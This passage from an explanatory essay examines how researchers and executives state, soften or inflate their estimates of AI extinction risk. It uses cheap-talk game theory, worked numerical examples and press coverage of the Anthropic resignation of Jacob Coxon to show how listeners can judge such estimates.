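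The misleading broadcast quote overstates her estimate. Some listeners will take it to mean even odds, and "none of us will be here" gives no hint that she is guessing. Rounding 9% up to "one in ten" is fine because one percentage point is tiny compared with her uncertainty, but the same reasoning doesn't justify rounding it down to "one in twenty".

### "Do you think this could kill everyone?"

Someone will probably ask Marta this question even if she came to talk about hacking, so she should have an answer ready. The question is about what could happen, so she has to start with "yes". She also needs to say how likely she thinks it is, because "yes" would also be true of an asteroid strike. She might answer, "Yes. I don't think it's the most likely outcome, but I'd put it at about one in ten by 2040."

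Marta should also check what the interviewer means by "this". If he has just been talking about a chatbot on his phone, the audience would take a plain "yes" to mean that the chatbot might kill them. She could say, "Yes, the much more powerful systems that companies are trying to build could, but not the one on your phone."

She can still decline to give a number if she makes her level of concern clear, but she can't honestly answer "I worry more about jobs" and stop there. Even if she spends more time worrying about jobs, the interviewer would take her answer as a polite "no".

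### When an editor cuts the qualification

Amodei's sentence at the Security Council began with a condition and used the word "could". The New Republic kept both in its article, but its headline said technology bosses had warned that AI "is" a "risk to humanity as a whole". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* similarly omits the condition about safeguards when it quotes the prospectus on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

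Marta can't stop an editor from quoting her selectively, but she can make it harder. "AI could kill everyone by 2040. I'd say one in ten" is easy to cut after the first sentence. "My rough guess is one in ten that AI kills everyone by 2040" is harder to cut because the guess, the number and the event are in one sentence. An editor could also keep only the reassurance from her full broadcast version, "It probably won't happen". The short version is safer in a recorded interview, and she can save the full one for live radio.

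A speaker isn't to blame for an edit that nobody could have expected. But if a clip makes her sound far more or less worried than she is, she should quickly publish her whole answer and ask the programme to correct the clip. She should act just as quickly when the clip makes her sound too calm, even though that error is less likely to embarrass her.

### When the employer has a different position

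After Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM. Suppose Marta works for a company that describes its safeguards the same way and has never published a probability. If she testifies on her own behalf, she can say, "This is my view. My employer hasn't given a figure," so that the senator knows the 9% is her own estimate.

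An employee testifying for an AI company can present its position as the company's. But if a senator asks what she herself thinks and she replies, "Our safeguards are among the strongest in the industry," the senator will assume that she isn't very worried. Her reply might be true, but a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still be building something that its own staff think could kill everyone.

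She should ask her employer before the hearing whether she may give her own view. If it refuses, she can say, "I'm here to give the company's position, and I can't give you my own." This is awkward, and the senator may guess that her own view is more alarming. He can then call a witness who is free to answer. If the company wants her to say that she has no view or that she agrees with its position, she should let someone else testify.

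## Judging whether someone else's estimate has been softened

A senator who hears a witness put the risk of extinction at "low single digits" can't see the witness's private estimate, and neither can reporters or colleagues. But a listener with some idea of how often people soften their estimates can judge how much to trust the answer.

### What "low single digits" tells the listener

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all speakers privately put the risk at 2% and half at 20%. Everyone who believes 2% tells a senator "low single digits". Each speaker who believes 20% gives that same answer with probability *s* and otherwise says 20%.

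If *s* is 0.5, out of 100 speakers, the senator gets the low answer from all 50 who believe 2% and from 25 who believe 20%. A third of these 75 people believe 20%, and the average private estimate across all 75 is 8%. In general, the chance that a low answer comes from someone who believes 20% is *s* / (1 + *s*).

| Share of 20% believers who soften (*s*) | Chance that a low answer comes from a 20% believer | Average private estimate behind a low answer |
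|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 10.5% |

Where softening is common, the senator therefore stops believing sincere low estimates. If *s* is 0.9, he should treat a witness's answer of 2% as 10.5%, even if she really thinks the risk is 2%. She can't fix this by insisting that she means it, because a witness who was softening her estimate could say the same.

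Softening also works less well as more people do it. If only one in ten does it, a speaker who believes 20% can lower the senator's estimate to 3.6%. If nine in ten do it, his estimate falls only to 10.5%, from the 11% he would have assumed before she spoke.

All of this assumes the senator knows *s*, but he has to guess it because nobody has run the surveys that could measure how much AI researchers censor themselves.

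### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what an informed speaker can convey this way to a listener whose decision affects them both. They found that the speaker reports only a broad category that her information falls into, and that she can convey more when her interests are closer to the listener's.

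Suppose an executive's private estimate could be anything from 0 to 40%, with every value equally likely. The senator wants rules that fit this estimate. The executive wants rules that would fit an estimate five points lower, because strict rules cost his company money. If the senator believed every number he heard, the executive would subtract five points. The senator would learn to add them back, and the executive would then subtract more, so exact numbers would soon be useless.

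The executive can still honestly say whether his estimate is below or above 30%. The senator then acts on the average of the range he names, which is 15% for "below" and 35% for "above". An executive whose estimate is exactly 30% wants the senator to act on 25%, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which answer he gives. An executive with a lower estimate prefers to say "below" and one with a higher estimate prefers to say "above", so neither gains by lying.

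| How much lower the executive wants the senator to go | Most answers the senator can usefully tell apart |
|---|---|
| 0 points | Any number, because the executive can be exact |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points or more | 1, so he learns nothing |

Game theorists call the last case "babbling". An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the two extremes: a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can't tell the listener anything useful.

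This theory fits the executive better than it fits Ruth, who puts the risk at 20%. She and the senator both want to prevent a catastrophe, so under the theory she should be able to tell him exactly what she thinks. She softens her estimate because she fears he will dismiss her if she gives him her real number, whereas the listener in the theory makes good use of whatever he hears.

The senator also needs to know whether the speaker wants the risk to seem higher or lower. An AI executive might want the danger to sound small to regulators and large to customers who are impressed by powerful products. If the senator can't tell which motive is stronger, he doesn't know whether to adjust the executive's estimate up or down.

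*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end are claims the listener can verify, where a speaker may withhold information but can't lie. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misreporting has a downside for the speaker in some of them.

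The senator can make softening harder by asking, "Is that the number you would give a colleague?" Many people who would use a vague phrase won't lie when asked directly. If *s* starts at 0.5 and half of the softeners admit to 20% when asked, the average private estimate among people giving low answers falls from 8% to 5.6%, so a sincere witness who gives a low answer is easier to believe.

### What the speaker said elsewhere

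If a witness gives a risk of 2% at a hearing and 20% on a podcast in the same week, a senator has good reason to suspect softening. The senator should still check that both numbers refer to the same event and period, since the witness could truthfully give 2% for extinction by 2030 and 20% for some catastrophe this century.

Secondhand reports of private remarks are weaker evidence. Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) points out that nobody can independently verify Jacob Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers are more afraid in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, a mild public statement from a senior researcher is more suspicious than the same statement from a junior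 one, but that can't show that any particular person softened an estimate.

Private remarks aren't always sincere either. In an office where everyone jokes about the end of the world, a new employee who puts the risk at 2% may say "we're all doomed" to fit in. Her calmer statement to a reporter might then be the one that accurately reflects her view.

### What people say after leaving a job

Former employees have less reason to protect a company, so their statements may be franker. Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly to speak more freely. But insiders can be frank too. After Paul Christiano had left OpenAI, Fortune (2023) quoted him as giving a "10 to 20% chance" of an AI takeover. In September 2026, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. That week, he said he didn't think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Ghaffary,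 *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

Christiano gave a number as an outsider, but when he joined the board he only called the risk "meaningful". A suspicious listener could see this as softening, but he also criticised OpenAI by name, which a new board member trying to play down the danger would be unlikely to do.

People also resign for reasons unrelated to extinction. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Alex Turner among the researchers who left over their concerns, but he quit Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal permitting "killer drones". His resignation doesn't show that he expects AI to cause extinction.

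Even researchers who speak frankly after leaving an AI laboratory may hope to be rehired, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Two months after resigning, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had made the right decision and might return to an AI laboratory.

### What Coxon's warning cost him

An action can be more convincing than words if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Economists call this a costly signal. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. He had been there four months, and employees must stay six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The Free Press Journal notes in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that other researchers who quit over safety had typically left after their shares vested.

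This is good evidence that Coxon was sincerely worried, but it doesn't show how likely he thought a disaster was. Someone who put the risk at 5% might also refuse to work on the technology. And equity is worth less to a person who expects a disaster before he can spend the money.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether keeping them undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* adds that he said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

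His OpenAI shares are weak evidence for or against trusting his warning, because the warning could have moved their price in either direction. Talk of extinction might lead to regulation and frighten investors, which would have lost him money, or it might make AI look powerful and attract investors, which would have made him money.

He also became famous, and Gizmodo called him "an overnight sensation". Fame could be worth more to him than the equity he gave up. But he had little reason to expect it, because earlier researchers who resigned with warnings attracted much less attention. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he had barely any online presence before and that the response surprised him.

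A stated intention is weak evidence of what someone believes because it requires no commitment. Coxon told the BBC that some AI workers were "considering buying land somewhere" because they feared instability, as Business Today reports in *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Buying the land would show that they were worried, but not necessarily about human extinction, since a farm would protect them better against riots.

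### Inflated estimates and the marketing charge

The same arithmetic applies to people who overstate the risk. Suppose everyone who believes 20% says so, but half of the people who believe 2% also say 20%. The people who say 20% then believe, on average, only 14%, so those who exaggerate make sincere warnings less believable. If half of each group gave the other group's answer, the senator's estimate would stay at 11% whichever number he heard.

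Listeners should therefore ask what a speaker gains by sounding alarmed. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups have been recruiting online content creators to spread warnings about AI. Creators who work with these groups have a reason to pick the most frightening number available.

Critics more often accuse the companies of using warnings of extinction as advertising. The communication professor Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both "alarmist and advertising". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks these warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, so his argument doesn't require anyone to have inflated an estimate and could apply even to a researcher who sincerely puts the risk at 20%.

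Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, alleges bad faith. He calls the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and complains that journalists repeat the percentages without asking for evidence. The complaint about journalists is fair, but a lack of evidence for a number doesn't show that the speaker disbelieves it. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies have helped spread the idea, but Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that it could in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

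If speakers were inflating their estimates, we would expect them to sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon described the opposite. Axios also reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI sounded "increasingly spooked" in conversations with its journalists over several months. These accounts are some evidence against the charge that the estimates are marketing, although people choose their words when they talk to journalists, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk. The staff could also be sincere while an executive repeats their fears for commercial reasons.

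The companies' paid advertising doesn't seem to rely on danger. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The pitch to investors may be different, but if a company thought fear sold its products, commercials would be an obvious place to use it.

People who dismiss the risk can have financial motives too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, has called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Several people who attended a Goldman Sachs conference told the BBC that he also rejected Coxon's comments there. He seems to have said much the same to different audiences, which suggests he means it, but he had reason to reassure all of them.

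### The insiders who laughed

After Coxon's warning, the BBC spoke to people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some responded with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated, because he offered so little detail or evidence.

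Anonymous sceptics are useful evidence because the usual reasons for softening hardly apply to them. A researcher who secretly feared extinction but worried about the "doomer" label could have ignored the BBC's questions instead of mocking the idea anonymously. These sceptics probably did hold low estimates, although readers can't check whether they own shares in an AI company.

Mocking AI warnings doesn't show how likely someone thinks the risk is. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, said people were joking partly because the warnings were old news to them. Someone could laugh at the sudden publicity and still put the risk at 10%. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. That is an argument against near-certainty, and many people who give a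 p(doom) of 10% would accept it.

The BBC's sources also can't show how common their view is, and neither can the worried researchers on frominside.ai, because each project found the kind of insider it was looking for.

### When a moderate view is only moderate

Many researchers who sound calm about AI risk are not hiding fear, so Coxon's claim about executives can't be applied to all of them. In the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or less, and they had little reason to soften their responses because nobody would publish the answers under their names.

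How many speakers are privately alarmed matters as much as how often they soften their estimates. Suppose one in ten people in a group privately puts the risk at 20%, and the rest put it at 2%. Even if nine-tenths of the alarmed people say 2% instead, the average private estimate among everyone who says 2% is 3.6%. A senator who assumed that half the group was alarmed would put that average at 10.5%.

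Someone can also reject one claim about extinction and accept another. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". An expert could agree and still think there is a 10% chance of disaster this century. She softens her estimate only if she lets a listener think that her doubts about imminent danger apply to the whole century.

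A reporter should have two statements from a named person before writing that she softened her estimate. Both should date from about the same time and cover the same event, deadline and conditions. The reporter should also ask her to explain the difference before publishing. She may have changed her mind or misspoken, or she may admit that she toned down the estimate for her audience.
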